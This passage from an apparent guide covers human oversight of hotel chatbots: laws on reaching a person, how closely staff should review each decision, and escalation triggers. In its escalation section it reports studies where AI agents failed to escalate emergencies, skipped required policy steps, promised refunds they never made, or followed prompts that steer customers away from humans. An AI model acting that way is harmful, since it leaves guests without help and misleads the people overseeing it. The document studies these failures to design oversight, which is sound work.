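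| Attorney General's regulations | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 for a pattern or practice of violations | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation |

The final text is weaker in most rows but tougher in the last, because a prosecutor no longer has to show a pattern.

Business groups objected mainly to the time limits. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, called the five-minute version too rigid and argued that gaps in its enforcement would undermine its goals. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes InternetWorks, a group of internet companies, as arguing that the bill would treat a free app and an online marketplace alike and lead companies to replace useful chatbots with static help pages. InternetWorks also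 warned that the limits would make agents hurry.

The California Travel Association and the Travel Technology Association also opposed the bill. Jobs were part of the dispute, since the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill and UNITE HERE, a union that represents hotel workers, supported it.

Some of InternetWorks' objections were out of date by the time the committee published them at the end of June. The June version of the bill didn't require a company to add phone support if customers could promptly reach a person by other means, and it excluded free services that offer paid upgrades. The warning about hurried agents is more convincing, because agents judged by how many guests wait longer than 15 minutes have a reason to end calls before solving the problem. The appointment option relieves some of that pressure, but the guest has to wait until the next day.

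Fifteen minutes is probably also too long. The committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. People don't always do what they tell a survey they will, but if these answers are roughly right, many guests will give up before the limit, and each one who gives up without reaching anyone raises the containment rate.

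### Spain's Ley 10/2025

Spain's customer service law sets stricter time limits and covers many more hotels. The official gazette (BOE) published it on 27 December 2025, and it entered into force the next day. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) gives companies twelve months to adapt, until 28 December 2026. Its preamble mentions six months, but the transitional provision sets the period at twelve.

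The law covers companies that serve mainly consumers in Spain, wherever they are established, if in the previous financial year they employed at least 250 people, had a turnover above €50 million, or had a balance sheet above €43 million. The figures for a whole corporate group count together. The balance sheet test matters for hotels because buildings are expensive. For example, a family company with 90 employees and a turnover of €14 million is covered if its two seafront hotels put €45 million on its balance sheet.

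Franchised hotels are harder to exclude here than in California. A covered company's franchised premises that are open to the public must also accept complaints and give the guest a reference number, though they can do this by connecting her to the company's central service. A hotel that sells mostly to conference organisers might argue that it doesn't mainly serve consumers.

Smaller hotels in Spain can't rely on a chatbot alone either. The country's general consumer statute requires any business that handles customer service by phone or electronically to guarantee direct personal attention. It doesn't set a waiting time, so a 20-room hotel can comply by having the owner answer the phone.

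#### Three minutes

Article 8 prohibits covered companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. A chatbot must offer the option to reach a person in its main menu and at any point in the conversation. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves at the beginning, so an email reply the next morning does not meet the requirement.

Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". The wording is ambiguous because it combines a percentage with an average. Suppose 20 guests ask for a person. Ten wait one minute, nine wait four minutes and one waits half an hour. The 19 shortest waits average about 2.4 minutes, so the company could claim that it met the standard even though only half the guests got an answer in under three minutes. A company that answers at least 95 of every 100 requests in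 under three minutes will comply on either reading.

Even under the stricter reading, the reported figure can hide bad service at night. If 1,000 guests ask for a person in a year and 30 of them do so between midnight and 6 a.m., the company could make all 30 wait an hour, answer everyone else within three minutes and report 97%. The law requires an annual measurement, normally for the whole country, so the figure can also hide long waits at one hotel. Anyone responsible for the service would need to check the figures by hour and by property to find these delays.

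A separate rule sets the same three-minute standard for answering phone calls. A call counts as answered only if the guest can explain her problem and ask for a person, so a recording telling her to hold doesn't count. She could still wait nearly three minutes for the automated system and nearly three more for a person. The company is not allowed to end her call because she has waited too long.

#### The same guest in Seville

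If the heating fails at 2 a.m. in a large chain's hotel in Seville, the guest has a much better claim to reach a person than she had in Denver. Article 14 ties customer service hours to the company's commercial hours, which for electronic business are the hours when customers can make transactions. A chain that sells rooms on its website all night therefore seems to need people available all night.

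The sentence about electronic transactions is hard to read as anything but a 24-hour requirement. A chain could argue that the same article expressly requires 24-hour service only for continuous basic services, such as electricity, and only for interruptions, and that this rule would add little if every website already had to provide 24-hour service. But most large hotels have a receptionist on duty at night who could take the request.

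If the guest is unhappy with the first person's help, she also has the right to ask for a supervisor or a quality department, which California doesn't give her. The supervisor or department must normally deal with her in the same conversation, but if the company can't transfer her within three minutes, it may contact her later the same working day.

The law regulates how companies handle complaints, but it doesn't specify how much a supervisor must be able to refund. Customer service must let customers obtain the refunds and compensation the law gives them. If the company rejects a complaint, it must address every point the customer raised and give specific reasons. It must respond to disputes about bills and wrongful charges within five days and resolve other complaints within fifteen working days. A guest disputing a smoking charge should therefore get an answer that addresses the sensor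 reading, not just a standard paragraph about the hotel's smoking policy.

The company must prove that it complied, and an accredited outside auditor must check its service measurements every year, or in some cases every two years for smaller covered companies. Breaches of these duties are minor infringements unless aggravating circumstances apply.

Spain's Ley 10/2025 protects fewer would-be guests than California's law. It defines a customer as someone who has bought something, made a contract or received a personalised commercial offer. If fraud software refuses a traveller's first booking, she may not meet that definition. In that case she can't rely on the law to reach a person, although she may still have a right to human review under Article 22.

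### What the European Union requires

EU law has no general equivalent of the Spanish right. The Consumer Rights Directive requires hotels and platforms that sell online to give guests a phone number and an email address before they book. Guests must be able to use these to contact the seller quickly and communicate efficiently. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, concludes that a chatbot can't be the only contact channel, but that EU consumers have no right to reach a person that applies in every sector. A narrower right has applied since June 2026 to some financial services sold online, when the seller uses automated tools to explain the contract.

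When the EU wrote its contact rules, a traveller who rang a hotel could generally expect to reach a person eventually. Voice assistants now answer phones too, and the directive doesn't specify who or what must answer.

#### Telling guests that they are talking to a machine

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The guest must find out by the first interaction at the latest, and a line deep in the terms and conditions is not enough.

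Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes a system's provider responsible for ensuring that people are told they are dealing with a machine. A hotel group that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name may count as the provider, in which case it can't leave disclosure to the software company. The article also requires a hotel that uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, so a phone assistant that infers anger from callers' voices needs a second notice.

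AB 1609 has a similar disclosure rule. A large company may not present its chatbot as human, and if a reasonable customer is likely to be misled, the company must correct the impression in the same medium as the conversation. An assistant called Maria that types "let me check with my colleague" clearly needs a disclosure, which must be spoken if the conversation is by phone.

Disclosure helps a guest decide whether to ask for a person, but it doesn't guarantee that she can reach one. A European hotel can comply with Article 50 by announcing "I am an automated assistant" at the start of a chat that has no option to transfer to staff.

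#### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission has proposed closing this gap with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November. The regulation would apply directly in every member state. It includes a right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. Neither report mentions a maximum waiting time or minimum opening hours, the details that made most of the difference between Denver and Seville.

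The proposal covers companies anywhere in the world that target EU consumers, as Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, and the GDPR and AI Act would prevail over it in a conflict. A right to reach a person in customer service would therefore not replace the review of decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Penalties could be far larger than California's. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements, or up to €120 million for a chain with a turnover of €2 billion. It also reports that the rules would not apply until twelve months after the regulation enters into force. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. If it entered into force in January 2028, guests would get the right in January 2029.

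According to the blog, the official reason for using a regulation is to make the rules uniform and reduce national additions, so Spain might not be able to keep its three-minute standard alongside a looser EU right. Until legislators settle this, a hotel group in Spain has to meet that standard, and one elsewhere in the EU has no reason to treat the proposal as law.

### Rules that put a person at the door

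Some places regulate the hotel building, mostly for security. These rules apply whether or not a guest is having trouble with a chatbot, but they can determine whether she finds anyone to help her.

New York City's Safe Hotels Act, in force since May 2025, requires hotels to have a licence and staff the front desk at all hours, though a trained security guard can cover it overnight. Hotels can still offer check-in kiosks, but someone must be at the desk. The guest with no heating can therefore go downstairs at 2 a.m. and speak to a person, whether or not her account address is in California. If that person is a guard, however, he may have no access to the booking system and no authority to move her, so a hotel that complies with the law would still need a manager on call.

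Since 2018, Japan's national rules have let hotels operate without a staffed desk if they have equipment that does the same job. The hotel must be able to verify guests' identities, monitor who comes and goes, handle keys properly and respond quickly in an emergency. National guidance describes a quick response as staff being able to reach the property in roughly ten minutes. Cities can set stricter conditions, so a design approved in one city may not be acceptable in another.

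The ten-minute guideline covers how soon someone arrives in person, which the Californian and Spanish limits don't. Call centre staff on another continent can answer a chat in 30 seconds, but they can't open a jammed door. A guest who is locked out of her room or worried about a smell of gas needs someone to arrive quickly more than she needs a quick reply.

Italy's dispute is over identity checks at arrival. Hosts there must check guests' identity documents and report their details to the police. Many short-term rentals had automated this: the guest uploaded a photograph of her passport and received a code for the door or a key box. In November 2024 the Interior Ministry said in a circular that hosts had to verify guests' identities in person.

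An association of rental operators challenged the circular, and the regional administrative court in Rome annulled it in May 2025. In November 2025 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, reversed that ruling and upheld the requirement that hosts see guests and compare them with their identity documents. The judgment appears to allow a live video link at the entrance, so the host may not have to be in the building.

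A flat in Rome therefore probably doesn't comply if it releases its door code after software matches a selfie with a passport. It probably does comply if a member of staff looks at the guest and her passport over live video before releasing the code. Check-in then becomes a human-in-the-loop decision, so a guest who arrives at 2 a.m. can't get in until someone answers the video call.

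## Choosing how closely people supervise each decision

A host in Rome has little choice about how closely a person supervises check-in. For most other guest-facing decisions, a hotel that meets the legal minimums can choose among four arrangements: prior approval (human-in-the-loop), live supervision (human-on-the-loop), after-the-fact review, and no individual review, in which staff set the software's limits in advance and monitor only the totals.

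Each of these forms of oversight can fail. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who approve decisions start rubber-stamping them when too many cases arrive, people who supervise live become less vigilant, and people who watch only totals discover harm to individuals late. It recommends combining these forms of oversight according to the stakes. A hotel can judge the stakes of most decisions with five questions.

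### Five questions to ask about a decision

An error's severity should be judged by the worst thing that could plausibly happen to a guest, because averaging across guests understates serious harm to one of them. For a room change, the worst case is that a wheelchair user can't get into the new bathroom.

How closely people supervise a decision should depend partly on whether someone can undo an error before it harms the guest. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026 guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats reversibility as a risk factor. For example, software can reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly but can't take back an email it sent to an outsider.

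How closely staff should check a decision depends partly on whether the guest would notice an error. A guest who is refused a late checkout knows at once and can complain, but one who pays €210 instead of €190 probably never finds out. Appeals won't reveal errors that guests can't see, so staff have to check for them.

The minimum number of reviewers a hotel needs is the number of decisions that arrive per hour times the minutes each review takes, divided by 60. Thirty decisions an hour at four minutes each keep two people busy without a break, so the hotel should plan for three.

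How closely people should supervise a decision depends partly on how long the guest can wait, including the time before anyone opens the case. If a four-minute review follows 20 minutes in a queue, the guest waits 24 minutes.

This list leaves out the likelihood of an error, which is central in older guidance. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) sorts decisions by the severity and probability of harm, and mentions reversibility and feasibility only in a footnote. But a hotel can rarely estimate the probability for unusual cases before launch, and if errors turn out to be frequent, adding reviewers is the wrong response. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, takes the view in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making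 (ADM)* (2026) that if software needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should fix it before putting it into use.

### Turning the answers into an assignment

The hotel can go down this list and stop at the first description that fits the decision:

1. An error is serious, and nobody could undo it before it harms the guest. A person approves the decision first.
2. A single error costs little, but errors can spread across many decisions before anyone complains. A person supervises live and can stop the software.
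3. Staff can reverse the outcome later and leave the guest little worse off. A person reviews it afterwards, on appeal if the guest would notice the error and by sampling if she wouldn't.
4. An error is minor and there is no outcome to reverse. Nobody reviews individual cases.

The number of cases and how long a guest can wait may then change the assignment. If there are more cases than staff can read, the hotel should send fewer for approval instead of spending less time on each. It can often do this by requiring approval only for outcomes that go against the guest. If a guest can't wait for approval, the software can apply a provisional outcome that does her no harm, such as holding the room while someone checks. If waiting won't harm the guest and there are few cases, approval makes sense even for decisions the hotel could reverse later.

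A hotel can test whether its approval step is real by asking what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate and live supervision to a switch. If a smoking charge reaches the guest's card at noon unless the manager objects, she is only supervising. She is approving the charge if it waits for her signature, however long that takes.

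The approval check should also be outside the chatbot. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system controls where possible, because a language model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. For example, the payment system should reject a €300 refund unless a manager has logged in to approve it.

People can keep control of automated decisions without reviewing each one. Baum and Laux use the term "anticipatory" for people who set the software's limits beforehand, inspect how it behaves and revise the limits. If a manager sets a €50 refund limit in March and never looks at it again, she has little control by December.

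### What a supervisor needs to make a difference

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome (causal power), access to the relevant facts (epistemic access), the ability to stay attentive (self-control) and a motive to intervene (fitting intentions). The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts a close version of these conditions and makes the organisation, not just the individual, responsible for meeting them. Both works rest on argument and on examples from outside hospitality, but a hotel can test its own supervision against each condition.

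Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the supervisor power to change something. A night receptionist may have an override button for failed identity checks, but it is a pseudo-option if the door lock accepts codes only from the identity software. Managers can also take away the power to override informally. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, according to the EDPS.

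To judge a smoking charge, a manager needs the sensor log, the housekeeper's photographs and the guest's account. If there is time, she should form a view before she sees the software's recommendation, because a recommendation tends to draw attention to the evidence that supports it. Having a meaningful choice may also affect how much supervisors feel they know. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

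Sterz and colleagues cite supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles as a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Watching room prices at 3 a.m. is similar. The EDPS checklist covers whether supervisors have a maximum workload per shift and whether they are free of other tasks while supervising. A lone receptionist who is also checking in guests is not free of other tasks, so her hotel would do better to have the software stop and call her than to expect her to watch a screen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the work should be stimulating and leave the supervisor some autonomy, which a hotel could provide by alternating an hour of reviews with an hour of other guest work.

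Reviewers need a motive to check automated decisions properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A hotel creates the same problem if it judges duty managers by how few refunds they pay. It also does so if its form requires a written explanation only when the manager disagrees with the software, because agreeing is then less work. Asking for one line of explanation in both cases removes that extra work for disagreeing.

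A supervisor needs to meet all four conditions to be effective. For example, a manager with authority, time and goodwill but no photographs can only guess whether someone smoked. If nobody on the night shift meets all four, the software shouldn't be able to issue that outcome at night.

Even a capable supervisor needs a remedy that works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the feasibility of an intervention as a separate condition, which depends on factors such as effort, cost and delay. A duty manager may have full authority to rehouse a guest at midnight, but she can't use it if every hotel in town is full, so she needs to see the case earlier, at six in the evening.

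### Ten decisions worked through

The table applies the procedure to an invented group with 100 hotels, 20,000 rooms and one support desk. The volumes are illustrative figures for a busy hour.

| Decision | Per hour | Guest can wait | Oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking answer | 40 | Seconds | No individual review | A wrong answer costs her the price of a garage. A manager approves each hotel's parking information when it changes. |
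| Late checkout | 100 | Hours | After-the-fact review, on appeal | She notices a refusal at once, and reception can reverse it before she has to leave. |
| Refund outside policy | 8 | A day | Approval of refusals and of payments over €50 | The policy didn't foresee her situation, and a wrong refusal may cost her money that she is owed. Staff sample the smaller payments. |
| Change to an accessible-room booking | 1 | An hour | Approval | She may not notice a mistake until she arrives, when the hotel may have no other room she can use. |
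| Relocation of an overbooked guest | 2 | Minutes | Approval, before she arrives | Nobody can give her the night back, and a manager can take account of a late arrival or a small child. |
| Nightly price | 7,600 | Seconds | Live supervision | One wrong price does limited harm, but an error can spread to hundreds, and guests rarely notice overcharging. |
| Fraud refusal | 4 | 15 minutes | Approval of refusals only | She may lose the last room in town. The hotel can hold it while someone checks. |
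| Failed identity check at midnight | 3 | Five minutes | Approval before turning her away | A mistake leaves her outside at night. A person can compare her with her passport at the desk or by video. |
| Smoking charge | 1 | Days | Approval | The hotel could refund it later, but she may not notice it, and waiting costs her nothing. |
| Account ban | Two a day | Days | Approval by two people | It blocks every later booking. If there is immediate danger, the software can suspend the account until they decide. |

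Seven of the ten kinds of decision need approval, but they make up only about 19 of the roughly 7,760 decisions in that hour, or one in 400. At four minutes each, they take 76 minutes, which two people can manage within the hour. Almost all the other decisions are prices. A hundred hotels with five room types each, selling 365 nights ahead, have 182,500 prices, and recalculating each one daily produces about 7,600 decisions an hour.

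Some businesses supervise similar decisions less closely. DBS, a Singaporean bank, used the PDPC's grid when it introduced software to screen transactions for money laundering, and chose to have people supervise the software rather than approve each decision, according to Computer Weekly. This approach may suit a hotel's fraud refusals less well, because a traveller needs the room that night, whereas a bank can often release a delayed payment the next day.

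Two people should approve a ban because the EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. The second reviewer adds little if each relies on the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated supervisors, they found a risk that sharing responsibility would lead neither to take it. The two reviewers should therefore write down their decisions before comparing them.

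Another hotel could reasonably choose differently. For example, the owner of a 12-room inn can approve every late checkout herself, since she has to tell the cleaner anyway.

### Approving every message

Suppose the group responds to an embarrassing chatbot answer by making an agent approve every message before it goes out. In a busy hour, 600 messages arrive and two agents are on duty. An agent takes a minute to read the question, the booking and the draft, so together they clear 120 messages. At the end of the hour, 480 guests are still waiting, and the last of them will wait another four hours for an answer. To keep up, each agent would have to approve a message every 12 seconds.

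Reviewers who have to approve every draft would probably stop reading them closely. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, each reviewer sees one error in 50 drafts, or about one every ten minutes, and it reads as fluently as the rest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to repeated requests for approval. It also reviews evidence that long use of automation weakens the skills a supervisor needs.

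The log will show that a person approved all 600 messages. Managers may then believe they have a safeguard and blame the agent when an error gets through, even though she never had time to find it. Properly checking every message would take ten agents. It is better to let routine answers go out without review and have the two agents handle the 19 cases an hour that need approval.

### Reviewing tonight's refusal tomorrow

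A traveller whose flight was cancelled finds the last free room near the airport at 21:40. Her card is foreign and her account is ten minutes old, so the fraud software refuses the booking and offers her an appeal. A reviewer reads her appeal at 9:20 the next morning, sees that the refusal was wrong and clears the account.

The reviewer had the power to change the outcome, knew the relevant facts, had enough time and wanted to help, but the traveller still spent the night in the terminal because the review came in the morning. The hotel would record her appeal as successful. Having more reviewers in the morning wouldn't have helped her, and neither would reviewing a larger sample of decisions. The EDPS points out that sample reviews may come after the harm.

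The software should have held the room for 15 minutes and sent the case to the night desk. If nobody can answer in that time, the hotel needs a default. Before choosing to refuse such bookings, it should work out what accepting them would cost. Suppose three in ten are fraudulent, and each of those costs the hotel €220 in lost payment and bank fees. Accepting all ten would cost €660, or about €94 for each of the seven honest travellers. A hotel might decide that this is too much.

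### The case for less oversight

Checking can cost more than the errors it prevents. If one of the group's 100 hotels has the wrong parking information, and questions are spread evenly, the chatbot gives 0.4 wrong answers out of 40 each hour. Paying for a €20 garage after each wrong answer costs €8 an hour. Checking all 40 answers takes 40 minutes, which costs €16 at €24 an hour. Checking would therefore cost twice as much as it saved, even if the reviewer caught every error.

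Delay can also make review pointless. Grab, a ride-hailing company whose case appears in the PDPC framework, matches drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. It concluded that people couldn't review that many matches and that a poor match rarely endangers anyone. Staff keep checking how well the model performs but don't review individual trips. The same reasoning applies to most room assignments.

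A third argument is that people are inconsistent. Two duty managers hear the same complaint about a cold room, and one pays €100 while the other pays nothing. The difference may come from how tired they are or how the guest speaks. Software that applies a rule would treat both guests alike. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes override accurate or fair outputs, and that supervisors are often the people whose mistakes the software was meant to avoid. The EDPS paper quotes a warning that combining people and software can produce "the worst of both worlds", with slow people holding up fast software and biased people making it less consistent.

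These arguments are convincing for room numbers, most individual prices and answers about parking. They are much weaker for refusals, because consistency is only useful if the rule is right. Software that refuses everyone with a new account is consistent, but it leaves some of those people with nowhere to stay.

A hotel can also make its managers' decisions more consistent without removing the managers, by writing down when to compensate guests for a cold room and how much, then having every manager separately decide the same 20 old complaints. If the managers disagree on eight of the 20, the criteria are too vague, and software built on their past decisions would have the same problem. The EDPS checklist similarly includes recording how often supervisors disagree.

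## Setting the rules and thresholds for escalation

Requiring human approval works for decisions a hotel can list in advance, such as bans and smoking charges. But many reasons to involve a person come up only during a conversation. For example, a guest might ask how to work the thermostat, then mention two messages later that the carbon monoxide alarm is beeping. The chatbot therefore needs triggers for escalation and a way to detect each one.

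A hotel should have at least six triggers for escalation: a request for a person, a reserved topic, an authority limit, repeated failed turns, signs of frustration, and low confidence. Frustration and confidence have to be estimated, but the other four should be fixed rules outside the language model that writes the chatbot's replies.

### The guest asks for a person

The most reliable way to detect that a guest wants a person is a "Talk to a person" button that stays on the screen throughout the chat. The system then doesn't have to interpret the guest's words, and a hotel in Spain also meets its duty to offer a person at any point. Guests will also type the request. A list of phrases catches "agent" but probably misses "is anyone actually there?", so a language model should also check each message.

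The instructions that companies give their chatbots can keep customers from reaching a person. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the airline policy from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service software. Under that policy, the AI agent must transfer a customer "if and only if" it can't handle the request itself. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on emotional customers, has the same rule for a travel agency. Read literally, the rule keeps a guest with the software whenever the software could handle her request, even if she has asked for a person, so a large hotel in Spain that copied it would break the law.

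Automatic tuning can introduce the same problem. *CAPO* (2026), which describes a method for optimising prompts, includes a customer service prompt with a step called "Minimizing Escalations". The step allows a request for a human only when no permitted action can complete the task. If a hotel relies on the prompt to protect a guest's right to reach a person, the next round of tuning could remove that right without anyone noticing.

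Some of these transfers will achieve nothing. In an example from *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated airline passenger demands compensation for a flight that has already landed and insists on a supervisor. The AI agent transfers the passenger, which the researchers call unhelpful because the policy forbids the refund. That judgment is reasonable if the only aim is to complete the task, but a supervisor may be able to make an exception, and some guests will accept a refusal only from a person. The hotel should grant every request for a person and count the transfers that changed nothing.

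The transfer should start as soon as the guest agrees to it, because she may then leave the chat. *τ²-Bench* (2025) reports eight errors by simulated customers in its telecoms conversations, and in all eight the customer ended the chat before the AI agent had made the transfer.

### Reserved topics

A reserved topic is one the software may not settle by itself, whatever its confidence level. Reserved topics should include injury, fire, threats, self-harm, discrimination and accessibility. Discrimination complaints belong on the list because the chatbot might deny or apologise for something nobody has investigated.

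Keyword lists are cheap and easy to check, but they raise false alarms and miss real emergencies. The word "smoke" catches "Can I smoke on the balcony?" and misses "There's a haze in the corridor and my eyes sting." *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in healthcare, where keyword detectors caught all 30 of the phrases they were built around but none of 30 paraphrases. The paraphrases were chosen to avoid the listed words, so this is close to a worst case. The detectors also raised false alarms when a patient denied having suicidal thoughts, and one of them matched "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number".

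Zheng's team gave five small open language models a checklist of danger signs and told them that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed 32% to 97% of the required escalations. They often named the danger sign in their written reasons but then chose a weaker action, such as asking a clarifying question. When the researchers added fixed rules that could override the models, the system missed 12% to 24% of the required escalations and escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that did not require it.

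These percentages come from 320 invented health-care cases that one researcher labelled, and a hotel would probably buy a stronger model. They still support running a word list and a language model side by side and letting either one start the escalation. Both should check every message, because two of the five models caught 16% and 5% of the required escalations when the danger sign appeared only after the patient's request.

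Running two detectors produces more false alarms. In the busy hour described earlier, with 600 messages, wrongly flagging 7% would create about 42 cases. At four minutes each, these would take 168 minutes, but two people have only 120 minutes in total. Staff should therefore start by reading just the flagged sentence in each message, which would take 14 minutes at 20 seconds each.

### Emergencies

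In an emergency, the software has to give the guest instructions and alert someone near her at the same time, because a message to the support queue is too slow. The instructions should be fixed text that the hotel has written, translated and checked with local emergency advisers in advance, because a language model might generate unchecked advice. The table gives examples for a hotel in the EU, where the emergency number is 112.

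| Emergency | What the guest sees at once | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in her room | Leave, close the door and set off the nearest fire alarm. Don't use the lift. Call 112 from outside. | The front desk starts the fire procedure and gives the fire service her room number. |
| Smell of gas, or a carbon monoxide alarm | Go outside into fresh air. Don't touch switches or light anything. Call 112 from there. | Staff clear the nearby rooms and keep everyone out. |
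| Serious injury or chest pain | Call 112 now. Unlock the door if you can. | A first-aider goes to the room, and a colleague meets the ambulance. |
| Threat from another person | Get behind a locked door if you can and call 112. You can keep typing if it isn't safe to talk. | The manager calls the police. Nobody rings the room, because the sound could put her in danger. |
| Risk of self-harm | The local crisis line and 112, with a message that a person is joining the chat. | A trained person takes over the chat, and someone goes to the room if she is in the building. |

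Even a short text needs expert advice. If the fire is in the corridor, leaving may be more dangerous than staying behind a closed door, so guests need separate instructions for when there is smoke outside the room.

The emergency number depends on where the guest is. A guest with an American phone in Lisbon needs 112, so the software should choose the number based on the address of the property where she has checked in. If she may be somewhere else, it should tell her to call the local emergency number, then ask her where she is.

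The staff alert should ring aloud and show the room number and the guest's exact words. If nobody acknowledges it within 60 seconds, it should ring the next person on the list, and then a staffed centre that can call the emergency services. The guest must get instructions immediately, without waiting for anyone to respond to the alert. These instructions matter even more in a flat with no staff on site, because the host may be an hour away.

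A chat message shouldn't set off the building's alarm by itself, since anyone could then force an evacuation by sending one. If the detector's result is uncertain, the software can add one line to its normal reply telling the guest to call 112 if anyone is in danger, while a staff member reads the message.

Some reserved topics are less urgent. A guest who reports slipping by the pool yesterday needs to hear from a manager the same day she writes, and the chatbot shouldn't offer her a voucher in the meantime.

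### Authority limits

Detecting when a payment would exceed an authority limit is simple in principle, because the payment system only has to compare two numbers. The limit should apply to the total for each booking, including upgrades and free nights at their normal price, because under a limit of €50 per payment the software can pay €50 twice.

A payment limit also can't stop the chatbot from promising money. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes airline conversations in which the customer agreed to an action and the AI agent never carried it out. A hotel can catch some of these cases by holding any reply that mentions a refund until the payment system shows a matching transaction.

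Software can read a policy and still skip the steps it requires. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on a complaint about a service outage. Company policy required them to offer a 30-day extension and then a 50% credit before paying any refund. The agents retrieved the policy in almost every trial, but they made the required credit offer in only 20, 14 and 20 out of 30 trials, depending on the set-up. The researchers also built a version in which a rule outside the model blocks the refund until the system has recorded the earlier steps.

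### Repeated failed turns

A failed turn is one in which the guest repeats a request that the software hasn't resolved. Failed turns can be hard to count because guests rephrase their requests. For example, "The heating is off", "it's still freezing in here" and "did you read what I wrote?" are the same request made three times, while "Can I have a blanket as well?" is a new request.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested whether models could judge if an AI agent's last reply followed an escalation rule in 371 customer support dialogues. The rule required the agent to escalate once the customer had raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A small model that received the whole rule in its prompt was right 56% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 82% when it answered narrow questions about the dialogue and ordinary code combined the answers. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, reached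 89% using extended reasoning, without the narrow questions or code. A hotel can therefore let a model judge whether two messages make the same request, but should use code to count the requests.

The limit of three attempts comes from the design of the test, so it doesn't show how patient guests are. Three attempts may be reasonable for a question about breakfast, but a guest who can't open her door should reach a person after one.

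### Signs of frustration

Software is poor at judging frustration. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system at NatWest, a British bank, that sorts fraud reports and disputed payments. Experts and a language model each rated its conversations on a series of yes-or-no questions. They agreed in 79% to 92% of cases on matters such as factual accuracy, but in only about 60% on frustration and empathy, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered by coin toss.

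A detector that looks for anger also misses polite guests, such as one who gives up and writes "Never mind, I'll find another hotel." Guests will learn to express anger if it is the quickest way to reach a person.

Frustration is also a late signal. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, found that staff who took over after frustration had built up were much less able to restore service quality. A hotel can use signs of frustration to move a case up the queue, but its other triggers should already have escalated most of these cases. Inferring anger from a caller's voice also falls under the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

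### Low confidence

Asking a model how sure it is isn't a very informative way to detect low confidence. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the models' stated confidence averaged between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. The researchers also tried to build an escalation rule from confidence alone, but the best version they found changed none of the models' decisions.

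Missing and conflicting information is easier to detect. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a system that transfers a customer when the situation falls outside its defined routines, when it can't retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence is low. Ordinary code can check whether the data arrived. A hotel's software could escalate when it finds no reservation under the guest's name, or when the website and the property's own records give different pool hours. Conflicts deserve particular attention because, in the health-care test, one of the small models chose an acceptable action in 0% of the cases with contradictory information, and another did so in only 12%.

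For routine questions, the hotel can estimate confidence from past results. If staff check 200 of the chatbot's refund decisions and find 170 correct, its accuracy on refunds is about 85%, give or take five percentage points. This is an average across all refunds, so it will be too high for an unusual refund and too low for a simple one.

### What to keep outside the model

| Trigger | Fixed rules | What a model can add |
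|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | Button, key press and phrase list; the transfer always goes through | Recognising other wordings |
| Reserved topic | Word list, emergency text and staff alert | Recognising paraphrases |
| Authority limit | Payment system checks the total for the booking | Finding promises in replies |
| Repeated failed turns | Counter with a limit for each kind of problem | Judging whether two messages make the same request |
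| Frustration | Effect on the guest's place in the queue | Estimating frustration |
| Low confidence | Checks for missing or conflicting data; comparison with a threshold | Identifying the type of question |

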